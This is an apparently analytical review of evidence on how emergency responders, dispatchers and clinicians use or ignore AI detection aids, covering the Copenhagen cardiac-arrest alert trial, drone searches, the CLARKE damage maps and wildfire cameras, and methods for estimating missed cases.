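People miss even more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites experiments in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This is partly because people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Almost none of the images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad can have shown her, so a reviewer would have been working in the worst of these conditions. Staged exercises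 with a casualty every few metres will overstate how vigilant reviewers would be on a real search.

Markers can add to the problem. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) investigates whether false markers lead people to stop searching early. Correct markers also carry a risk, because people often miss faint targets after finding an obvious one. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images* suggests that this probably happens with aerial pictures too. At the coach crash, the six correctly marked passengers could make the operator less likely to find the other four.

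### Clinicians who ignored good advice

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians (surgeons, physicians and other trained staff) 12 simulated cases of injured children. A voice read out the ambulance report and the examination findings while a clock counted down. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery. Some cases came with no support, some with a running summary of the patient's data, and some with the summary plus recommendations at the end. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong.

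Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without support and about 65% with recommendations. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations. The summary alone brought no clear improvement. These averages could suggest that the clinicians used the recommendations well, but the individual decisions show otherwise:

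| When the recommendation appeared | Decisions | Changed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation was right and the clinician's answer was wrong | 66 | 15 (23%) |
| The recommendation was wrong and the clinician's answer was right | 31 | 2 (6%) |

Bad advice did little harm, but the clinicians kept 51 wrong answers after seeing correct advice. In another third of cases, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether, several because the advice seemed to lack nuance. Correct advice turned wrong answers into right ones in 15 of 408 decisions, a gain of less than four percentage points. Some of the nine-point gain must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from answers that clinicians first gave after seeing the advice, or from chance.

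These clinicians seldom deferred to the advice when they disagreed with it, whereas Holbrook's participants did so in most disagreements. The clinicians were experts and had more information, including the patient's data as well as the advice. They had also often decided before the examination findings came in, and time pressure seems to make people stick to their first decision.

Mastrianni and colleagues review three experiments on time pressure, none of which involved experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction at the start of the task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues gave advice after people had made a first judgement, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who got advice first answered faster than those who got it later, and about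 as accurately. The order in which a medic sees the casualty and the map may therefore matter most when she is in a hurry.

False alarms give people another reason to ignore an aid. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. An aid prone to false alarms reduced compliance, which is acting on an alert, while one prone to misses reduced reliance, which is taking no action when the aid raises no alert. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. At a real crash, false alarms are much easier to notice than misses, so crews may lose trust in alerts much faster than in a map with no alerts.

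This affects where a service should set its reporting threshold, because the cost formula assumes that crews visit every marker. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detector's recall from 80% to 95%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of markers that crews visit from 95% to 75%. The share of casualties that crews reach by following markers then falls from 76% to 71%. These figures are invented, but a service could measure its own by running exercises at different thresholds and counting how many markers crews visit.

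### Trials of speed

Jain and colleagues randomly assigned 40 paramedic students in Canada to triage a simulated crash with or without a drone, 20 by day and 20 at night. The scene had ten vehicles on a disused runway and ten actors made up to look injured. Students in the drone group started at a screen, where they directed the pilot and camera operator and could speak to casualties through a loudspeaker. They then walked into the scene to finish the triage.

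| Median time to finish triage | With drone | Without drone |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8.9 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Night | 11.0 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The review by Zhang and colleagues wrongly reports these differences as time that the drone saved. The students spent the extra minutes at the screen, and their time among the casualties did not differ significantly between the groups. If the drone reached the crash before the ambulance, a crew could watch the video on the way, which might eliminate the delay. EMS1 reports that a similar trial found no significant difference in how quickly students spotted hazards.

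The trial provides little evidence about trust. No software assessed the casualties in the camera video, so there were no wrong outputs to follow or overrule. Every student also put every casualty in the right category, with or without the drone, so the scene was too easy to show any effect on accuracy.

In a more recent experiment that did use AI advice, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, had 13 people from a university search for victims in a computer game while a camera tracked their eyes. A language model gave directions on request. With it, players rescued more victims per move and scored higher, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. They also spent more time looking at the chat panel. Each request briefly revealed how close the victims were to death, which players could not otherwise see, so this information may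 explain the gain better than the advice does. Oveisi and Manjunatha report that "experts" kept scanning the scene while "novices" relied passively on the model. However, they sorted players into these groups by tests of attention, and none of the players were rescuers.

### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the aid makes mistakes. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people relied less on a cancer-marking aid when Kunar and Watson (2023) described it as more fallible. According to *The message matters* (2024), they tended to search the images more thoroughly. But Holbrook's robot also warned people that it was fallible, and most still deferred to it. A warning may work better when it gives people something to do, such as searching the rest of an image.

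Showing the software's confidence in each output would be more specific, and may help with false alarms if the figures are calibrated, which they may not be in fog or smoke. It would not help with omission errors, because a person the detector missed has no marker and so no confidence figure. A map could instead shade each sector by its probability of detection.

In the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs and sometimes increased it. They could raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when the clinicians thought the explanations were poor. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) cites imaging research in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. A busy medic also has little time to read explanations.

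The evidence is better for having people judge for themselves before they see the output. Kunar trained students to look for cancers in mammograms with the help of red boxes that marked possible cancers. In each condition they saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box was in the right place on 60 of these, in the wrong place on 20 and absent on 20. Students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before the boxes appeared than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When the boxes were optional, students used them on only 34% of trials. A drone operator could likewise scan a frame before switching on the markers.

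This remedy has two weaknesses. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on the first look when they knew markers would follow. Holbrook's participants also judged first, but they changed their minds in most disagreements. Looking first probably helps most when people can recheck the image after seeing the markers, as Kunar's students could.

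Mastrianni and colleagues note that slowing people down, by requiring a provisional decision or delaying the advice, can also make them less likely to accept the advice whether it is right or wrong. That would have made matters worse for their clinicians, who already ignored most corrections. *Errors in visual search* (2025) describes a method that slows people without suggesting an answer, by highlighting every item that could be a target, not only the suspicious ones. People then missed fewer faint targets but took longer. The equivalent for drone images might be to step the operator through the picture square by square. That could suit a second search of a wood but would take too long in the first minutes after a crash.

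Training that only shows people a system's failures does not seem to be enough to stop them from relying on it too much. Half of the main group in the smoke-filled hallway had just seen the robot fail, and they still followed it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI even kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A crew trained with software that misses people under blankets might also overlook them when the radio link fails and the software is unavailable. Trainers therefore need to tell people which outputs were wrong, and researchers need to test those people afterwards on new errors.

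### Students, simulators and working crews

Experience protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
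|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a trial with few errors would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Results from students may therefore overstate how much experienced crews over-trust the output, but they are unlikely to be entirely misleading.

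Working crews also differ from students in their reliance on drilled protocol. In interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), staff said they fall back on it under stress. "We just go off of protocol," one said. This could protect patients if the protocol requires medics to check for bleeding whatever colour the icon is. But if it requires them to start with the red icons, the same discipline could make them follow the software's mistakes more consistently than students would.

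None of these experiments gave a working ambulance or search crew a casualty map with planted errors. A staged exercise would suit such a test. Organisers could delete the markers of some casualties, add a few false markers and randomly assign crews to work with or without the map. Comparing medics with and without machines, as the DARPA finals did, shows the overall benefit but not what happens to the people the machines miss.

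Such an exercise would have to be fairly large. Suppose crews without the map overlook 10% of the chosen casualties, and crews with the map overlook 30% of the same casualties when the map doesn't mark them. Organisers would need about 62 observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With four unmarked casualties per run, that is 16 runs with the map and 16 without, plus some extra runs because one careless crew may miss several people. Organisers would also have to send in searchers afterwards to find anyone the crews missed, because a volunteer left outside on a cold night could be harmed.

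## Trials in live emergency calls

Dispatchers have already used AI alerts during real emergency calls about cardiac arrest. The patient is unconscious because the heart has stopped pumping blood, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what someone else says, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, and a good service should detect an arrest within the first minute, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021).

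In emergency calls, as in scene assessment, software interprets a live feed and a person must quickly decide whether to trust it. But missed cases are much easier to count in emergency calls. Denmark keeps a national registry of cardiac arrests, so researchers can find the arrests that neither the software nor the dispatcher recognised during the call.

These trials' findings about alerts and the people who receive them probably apply to drones and robots too. The recall figures do not, because in an emergency call someone has already noticed the patient and rung for help, whereas a drone may never photograph a casualty. A dispatcher also hears all the audio the software analyses and can ask the caller another question, while a medic looking at a casualty map usually hasn't seen the images behind it.

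### The model against dispatchers, on recordings

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested a model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls to Copenhagen's dispatch centre in 2014, 918 of them about cardiac arrests. The model, built by the Danish company Corti, turns speech into text and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. Its designers made it ignore background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs had sounded too much like the gasping breaths of a person in cardiac arrest.

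| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly left alone) | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Precision | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The model recognised 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed only 10 that they recognised. These counts are limited evidence for giving dispatchers the alerts, because Blomberg and colleagues scored the model on its output at the end of the call, and a dispatcher needs that output much sooner. By then, the transcript may also contain the dispatcher's own instructions for chest compressions, which would make an arrest easy to recognise.

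The two also tended to miss the same calls. Both missed 136 of the 918 arrests, compared with about 40 expected if their errors had been independent, so the model added less than an independent check would have.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Copenhagen service then tested the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model updated its estimate every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system used a random number generator to select whether to show the dispatcher an alert. In the control group, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display the alert. The trial excluded calls that the model did not flag.

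The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. It gave no reason or confidence level, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). Dispatchers were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert if they thought it was false.

The trial randomised 5,242 calls. Most turned out not to be arrests, and the researchers also excluded some real arrests, such as those where someone had started resuscitation before the call. That left 654 for the main analysis:

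| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the 95% interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better.

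The model worked about as well live as it had on recordings. On the calls it processed, its recall was 85.0%, against 77.5% for dispatchers. However, the servers were too small, so the model processed only 75% of incoming calls, a problem that a test on recordings could not have revealed. If the unprocessed calls were typical, the model flagged about 64% of all cardiac arrests in the period, fewer than the dispatchers recognised by themselves.

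### Why a better detector did not help

The model could have outperformed dispatchers without improving their decisions for several reasons, and the published figures allow a rough test of each.

On average, the alert came 83 seconds into the call, about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, so late alerts are a poor explanation for the missed arrests. The alert could still have come too late to save time. The protocol required dispatchers to ask again about consciousness and breathing, which may well take 20 seconds. If it did, a dispatcher who followed the protocol would have recognised the arrest no sooner than without the alert.

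High recognition in the control group left the trial little room to show an improvement. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those in the control group, because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and these tended to be easier to recognise. This was foreseeable from the earlier recordings, in which dispatchers had recognised 85% of the arrests that the model flagged. Blomberg and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points to the control group's rate.

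The hardest calls for both people and software are those in which the caller's description is misleading. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the cardiac arrests that the model missed during the live period. In 31% of them the caller described a completely different condition, in 28% the caller reported normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier. The model was trained only on Danish calls, whereas some dispatchers also speak English or German.

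The trial was also too small to detect a modest improvement in recognition, although its result rules out a large one. If the true gain were the 2.6 points observed, researchers would need about 1,740 arrests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take about seven years at Copenhagen's rate.

Dispatchers disregarded some correct alerts. They missed 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the alert group, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. The best estimate is that the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses they could have prevented, although this difference could be due to chance. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the limited effect to a lack of compliance and regret not giving dispatchers more training. Preparation consisted of four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and a one-month pilot.

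Dispatchers were usually right to ignore the alerts, so training may not be the main problem. In the alert group, 82% of alerts were false. Obeying every alert in both groups would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 unnecessary full cardiac-arrest responses, so alerts that would have changed what the dispatcher did were right only about 3% of the time. Laboratory studies suggest that false alarms teach people to trust their own judgement over the alert.

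By the threshold formula, following the alerts is still worthwhile if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. Many services would probably accept that ratio, since the extra responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. But a service that wants its staff to follow the alerts needs to tell them that 97% are wrong and explain why they should follow them anyway, because otherwise they will reasonably conclude that the software is broken.

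Some learning may also have spread between the groups. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so an alert on one call could have made them more attentive to a similar later call for which the system did not display its warning. Randomising whole dispatch centres would avoid this but would require a much larger trial.

### Later trials

Few researchers have followed Copenhagen's example. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. Another 11 developed models and tested them on past data, but none tested its model on data from elsewhere or checked whether the model's probabilities were calibrated.

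The second randomised trial found a small benefit. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish dispatch centres at times when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Their model ranked the patients using the nurses' notes and questionnaire answers rather than call audio, and in half of the cases the screen marked the patient at highest risk. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, which were usually measured when a crew arrived.

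Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the recommendation and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 cases. They followed the recommendation 81% of the time when they could see it. In the control group, where they could not, they picked the same patient 54% of the time.

This evidence is fragile. The p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could make the result non-significant. They stopped the trial at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also seem to have asked for a new comparison when the first one put them in the control group. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

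If the benefit is real, the type of decision may explain why this tool helped and Copenhagen's did not. Without help, the Swedish dispatchers did little better than picking a patient at random, which would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so they had little reason to prefer their own choice. Following a wrong recommendation also didn't send out an extra ambulance. A drone system that suggests which of several known casualties to visit first may therefore be easier to use well than one that raises an alarm about a new casualty.

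The Swedish trial also tested one proposed remedy for misplaced reliance by using colour to show dispatchers how confident the software was. Recommendations marked as high-confidence were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the rest. Dispatchers followed the two kinds almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time, so they apparently did not use the confidence marking.

Most newer models have not reached trials in live calls. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combined call transcripts with patients' medical histories to detect strokes in Bergen, Norway. On past calls, its recall was 81.0% and its specificity 79.6%. It also identified 9 of 14 strokes that the dispatch centre had missed.

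In that test, 23% of the calls were about strokes, and just over half of the model's alarms were correct. But the Bergen centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and only about 415 of them come from stroke patients whom no doctor has already assessed. At the same recall and specificity, the model would raise about 31 false alarms a day on live calls, and only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the threshold, so these figures could improve, but dispatchers in Copenhagen had trouble even with alerts that were correct 18% of the time.

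### Randomisation and rare disasters

Randomisation separates the effect of the software from everything else that changes when a service adopts it. The Copenhagen trial suggests that the alerts prevented about eight misses among 1,110 cardiac arrests, which is less than one percentage point. Dispatchers there recognised 72.5% of arrests in 2014 and 77.5% during the trial, so a service that switched on the alerts and compared the two periods might have credited the software with five percentage points.

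Showing that alerts save lives would take far more data. The Copenhagen researchers told Zicari and colleagues that a trial of patient outcomes would need several centres or about eight years. That estimate may be optimistic. If recognition doubled a patient's chance of survival from 5% to 10%, and dispatchers acted on every alert, overall survival would still rise by only about half a percentage point, because dispatchers already recognise most of the flagged arrests. Detecting a rise that small would take about 120,000 arrests.

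A casualty map covers a whole scene, so a trial would have to randomise incidents rather than individual casualties, and mass-casualty incidents are much rarer than cardiac arrests. If the map cut the share of casualties whom crews initially overlook from 20% to 10%, a trial would need about 76 incidents to detect the difference, assuming ten casualties per incident and a modest correlation of 0.1 between casualties at the same incident. A region with four incidents a year would take 19 years, and the software would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

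Services could get results sooner by pooling incidents across regions or by running the trial on routine road crashes and missing-person searches. They would learn about ordinary work from these trials, but might learn little about floods or earthquakes. Safety concerns can also narrow a trial. Spangler and colleagues included only low-priority patients to limit the harm from wrong recommendations, so their result does not cover the patients whom errors could harm most.

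Hiding the model's output from a control group also raises an ethical problem. In Copenhagen, the model flagged 32 arrests in the control group that the dispatcher never recognised. The trial was defensible because nobody knew whether showing alerts would help, and dispatchers in the alert group still missed 22 arrests. At a crash, a trial could hide the map from the control crews until they declare the scene clear, then reveal it and send them to any marker they had not visited. Those crews would search as they do now, with an extra check at the end, and any casualty found then would be a miss that current methods don't count.

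## Records of deployed systems

Most emergency services adopt software without a randomised trial, so the evidence about its performance comes from what they record while using it. Real use includes the weather, terrain and equipment faults that exercises tend to leave out. But misses are seldom recorded, and most publicised cases are successes.

### Searches for missing people

In 2021, rescuers in Poland used SARUAV to find a missing man. The software, from the University of Wrocław, marks possible people in drone photographs for an operator to check. The search was the only success among the three that Murphy and Manzini knew of in 2023, and the man was standing in open ground, about the easiest target for a detector. One success in three searches is compatible with almost any success rate (95% interval about 1% to 91%). The two failures are also hard to interpret, because software cannot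 find someone the drone did not photograph.

In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers used software to look for Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber who had disappeared on Monviso the previous September. Clues from his phone narrowed the search to 183 hectares around the north face, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. Drones took 2,600 photographs there in five hours, and the software analysed them in an afternoon. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that it highlighted a series of "suspicious spots", including some red pixels. After a delay for rain and fog, the rescuers flew a drone back to that location and found that the red pixels were the helmet on Ivaldo's body.

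Conditions in the Monviso search made the software's task easier, because phone data had ruled out most of the mountain, the drones took about 14 pictures per hectare, and a red helmet stands out against rock and snow. In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a similar method flagged thousands of images of forested mountainside, and reviewers forwarded none of them. To judge the Monviso method, another rescue team would need to know how many suspicious spots the Italian team had to check and how many were false alarms.

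Novinky.cz's *AI dron v akci* reports that a drone with AI found lost hikers in New South Wales within hours in 2026, and suggests that the search could otherwise have taken days. That may be right, but nobody ran a comparison search without the drone, and drones without detection software saved only about three minutes in the trial in Ireland and Wales.

Finding victims with AI is harder in floods than in mountains. Murphy and Manzini have searched for flood victims themselves, and their African Mirror article, *Why drones and AI can’t quickly find missing flood victims, yet*, explains why current software is inadequate. A victim may be under water, covered in mud or tangled in debris, and no set of aerial training images shows people in that state. A detector trained on hikers will therefore probably miss many of them. Lowering its threshold would produce more false candidates than reviewers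 could handle, or would send search teams through debris and muck to check them.

Even a correct detection can send a team to the wrong place. Searchers often tilt the camera forwards, so the person in the picture is not directly below the drone. On flat ground, the person's distance from the point below the drone is the drone's height multiplied by the tangent of the viewing angle from the vertical. If the drone is 100 metres up, someone seen at 60 degrees is 173 metres from that point. Software can correct for this if it has the height and the camera angle, but Murphy and Manzini say that searchers rarely know them.

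One suggestion is to give the software an easier task. Floodwater often leaves bodies and debris in the same places, so a program can mark piles large enough to contain a person, or objects with artificial colours, straight lines or right angles. A responder then looks at the marked images and decides where to send teams. A program has already identified such piles in an aerial image taken after a flood. To find out whether this helps, a service would have to record how many piles its teams searched per victim found, and how many victims were found elsewhere.

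### Damage maps after hurricanes

Software that maps damage has a fuller record, largely because one group of developers has published the problems with its own system. That system, CLARKE, labels each building in a drone survey on a scale from no damage to destroyed, and a second model labels roads. Florida used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Texas A&M (2026), which built CLARKE, reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on it by November 2026.

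*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the version of CLARKE that Florida used learned from 17,624 buildings in six disasters. Annotators labelled 21,716 buildings in total, and the team kept the other 4,092, from four different disasters, for testing. This was sensible because the next hurricane will also be one the model has not seen. The university therefore overstates this version's training data when it says that CLARKE learned from images of more than 21,000 homes in 10 disasters.

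On the test buildings, the model's macro F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each of the five labels, so a rare label such as "destroyed" counts as much as "no damage". As with other damage datasets, the reference labels came from images rather than ground inspections.

During the two hurricanes, the model labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, and the research team inspected every output before emergency managers received it. The team has not yet measured how the maps affected the response.

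Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, describe problems with a model used at Dekle Beach, Florida. The wireless link was so limited that the image was sent at reduced resolution, with each pixel covering 25 cm of ground. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels changed. The building outlines were also misaligned with the image, and correcting this changed 39.1% of the labels.

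These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected, so both probably come from one small map. They measure how many labels changed, not how many were wrong. In their later paper, Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1% as a loss of performance, but nobody can tell which labels were right without inspecting the buildings.

Manzini and colleagues waited about a day between hearing that a drone had collected images and being able to run the model on them. In one case, someone carried the data to the emergency managers by hand, and the model could not run until after the drone teams had left. Texas A&M quotes Manzini as saying that CLARKE produces assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. Those minutes cover only the computing, so an emergency manager in 2024 would still have waited about a day for the map.

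A larger test followed in May 2026, when agencies in Florida and Missouri flew nine surveys for an exercise. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, report a micro F1 of 0.834 on 320 buildings and call the building model mature. When each building gets one label, micro F1 is the share of labels that are correct. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. The exercise suggests that CLARKE labels most undamaged buildings correctly, even in a state it had not trained on. It provides little evidence of whether the model can detect damage, and Manzini and colleagues also consider it a weak test of that.

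The road model did much worse. It labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, whereas the researchers put the true figure at about 5%. Even if it caught all the damage, at most about one in seven of the metres it flagged were damaged. In one survey, it marked nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar, and map lines that ran beside a road instead of along it caused false reports. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the model is not ready for operational use.

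Florida had already used a road model of the same design in 2024. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, judged from sample outputs and conversations with responders that it had been useful early on, when information was scarce. But in tests, even with the road lines moved into place by hand, the model's F1 was 0.91 for clear roads, 0.26 for total damage and 0.005 for partial damage, so it almost never labelled partial damage correctly.

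The responders' habits help explain why they were satisfied. They immediately inspected roads marked as damaged, but largely ignored labels marking roads as clear. So they could tell the researchers about false alarms, but would learn that a road marked as clear was blocked only if a crew happened to drive down it. They also accepted more errors if the map came sooner, which is reasonable when they would otherwise have no map.

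Responders have not pressed for better evidence. When the team trained 91 of them, they asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model and were mostly interested in whether the output would fit existing tools. In November 2026, a month after the critical findings on roads appeared, Texas A&M was still presenting the road analysis as a way for crews to find routes around damage. An agency that relied on this publicity would get a very different impression from one that read the developers' own paper.

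### Wildfire cameras

Fire services use hilltop cameras and video analysis software to spot smoke. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes a system in which the software sends suspicious clips to staff on duty, who decide whether each one shows a fire. If they think it does, the system alerts fire crews by text message or telephone, and the crews go and look. The designers set the software to miss as little as possible and accept some false alarms, but they warn that more false alarms add significantly to the staff's workload.

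A fire service needs four counts from the same season to judge such a network: fires that the software reported first, fires that callers reported first, alarms with no fire, and fires that burned for some time before anyone reported them. A count of fires that the software "detected" is much less useful, because it may include many that callers had already reported.

California's public network has 699 camera sites. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculates that 49.8% of the state's 817 recorded ignitions in 2024 were within 10 km of one. This is an upper limit on what cameras with a 10 km range could have detected, because it includes fires hidden from view, such as those behind a ridge. If the software recognised 70% of the fires in range, it would detect about 35% of all fires, and a supplier could quote either percentage as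 the detection rate.

The upper limit depends heavily on the assumed range, which the study varies from 5 to 50 km. The study aims to compare the cameras with a proposed drone network, which in the simulation would detect 27.2% of the 2024 fires for $20 million or 57.9% for $50 million. Neither set of figures comes from counting actual alarms.

### Estimating what nobody found

The publicity around successes would matter less if agencies also published the number of attempts. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026). Not all of these involved AI, but with so many searches, a few finds in the news are little evidence of the success rate. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, for example, describes how drones found a climber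 in the Himalayas and a hiker near Los Angeles, but includes no search in which a drone flew over someone without detecting them. Such a miss is discovered only if someone later finds the person.

Where there are many events and two separate ways of finding them, an agency can estimate how many both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose that over a season the software finds 80 fires, callers report 60, and 48 fires appear on both lists:

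| | Callers reported it | Callers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 48 | 32 |
| Software did not | 12 | unknown |

The callers' 60 fires serve as a test set for the software, which found 48 of them, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all fires, its 80 finds imply a total of 100:

total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different fires, so about 8 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. With counts of this size, the 95% interval for the total runs from 92 to about 108, so the number of unseen fires could be from 0 to about 16.

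The agency also has to match the lists correctly. If it fails to recognise that 8 of the 48 shared fires are the same event, perhaps because a caller gave the wrong valley, the overlap drops to 40. The estimated total then rises to 120, with 20 fires on neither list.

The larger problem is that the method assumes the two sources are independent. Suppose another 50 fires burn in valleys with no camera and nobody living nearby. The counts are still 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and both sources missed 58 fires.

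The emergency calls that Blomberg and colleagues studied in Copenhagen show how badly the formula can underestimate the number of cases missed by both the model and the dispatchers. Both recognised 655 cardiac arrests, the model alone recognised 117, and the dispatchers alone recognised 10. From these counts, the formula estimates that both missed about 2, but the national registry showed that both had missed 136. Some calls were difficult for both, so the large overlap mostly reflected how good both were at recognising the easy ones.

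Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose 100 fires start in remote hills, where the cameras find 70% and callers 10%, and another 100 start near towns, where the cameras find 20% and callers 70%. Across both areas, the software finds 90, callers report 80 and only 21 appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of 343 instead of 200. Estimating each area separately gives the right answer, 100 for each, because within each area the sources are independent. An agency should therefore split its records by terrain, time of day and anything else that affects both sources.

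Staff can create dependence too. If a caller reports smoke and an operator turns a camera towards it, the software's alarm a minute later is not independent of the call. The agency can exclude such alarms only if it has logged when the call came in and who moved the camera. A third source, such as an end-of-season survey of burnt ground, would help check the estimate, as the registry did in Copenhagen.

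The method can't be applied directly to missing people, because a search usually stops as soon as anyone finds the person, which leaves no overlap to count. An agency can instead take everyone who was eventually found where a drone had photographed the ground while they were there, and calculate the share that the software flagged. If 4% of the Norwegian Red Cross's searches produced such a case, and all of them used detection software, there would be about 60 cases a year. If the software missed none of them, that would be just enough to support a claim that its miss rate was at most 5%. The result would still probably overstate the software's performance, because the calculation excludes people who are never found, and they tend to be the hardest to see.

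### What to log

An agency can do this analysis only if it has kept the right records, including those from searches that found nobody:

| Record | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The originals, the copies the software received, and the time, position, height and camera angle of each | Whether the person was in the picture, and whether shrinking the image hid them |
| Area covered | The ground the camera could actually see, and in how much detail | Whether a blank area on the map was empty or unsearched |
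| Software version | The exact model, the maps it used and any corrections by hand | Whether an update fixed an error or introduced one |
| Thresholds | The setting in use, and the scores of candidates below it | Whether a lower threshold would have found the person, and how many false alarms it would have added |
| Operator action | Which candidates each person viewed, accepted or rejected, and when | Whether the software or the reviewer missed the person |
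| Final outcome | Where, when and how someone found the person, with their clothing, position and cover | Whether there was a miss at all |

Without the log, an agency cannot tell why a drone search missed someone and may spend its money on the wrong remedy. Suppose a walker finds a missing man in a wood that a drone searched two days earlier. If the camera never covered that part of the wood, the agency needs a better flight plan. If he is in an image but the software scored him just below the threshold, the agency can work out how many more false alarms a lower threshold would have produced. If the software flagged him and a tired reviewer dismissed the marker, a better detector would not have helped.

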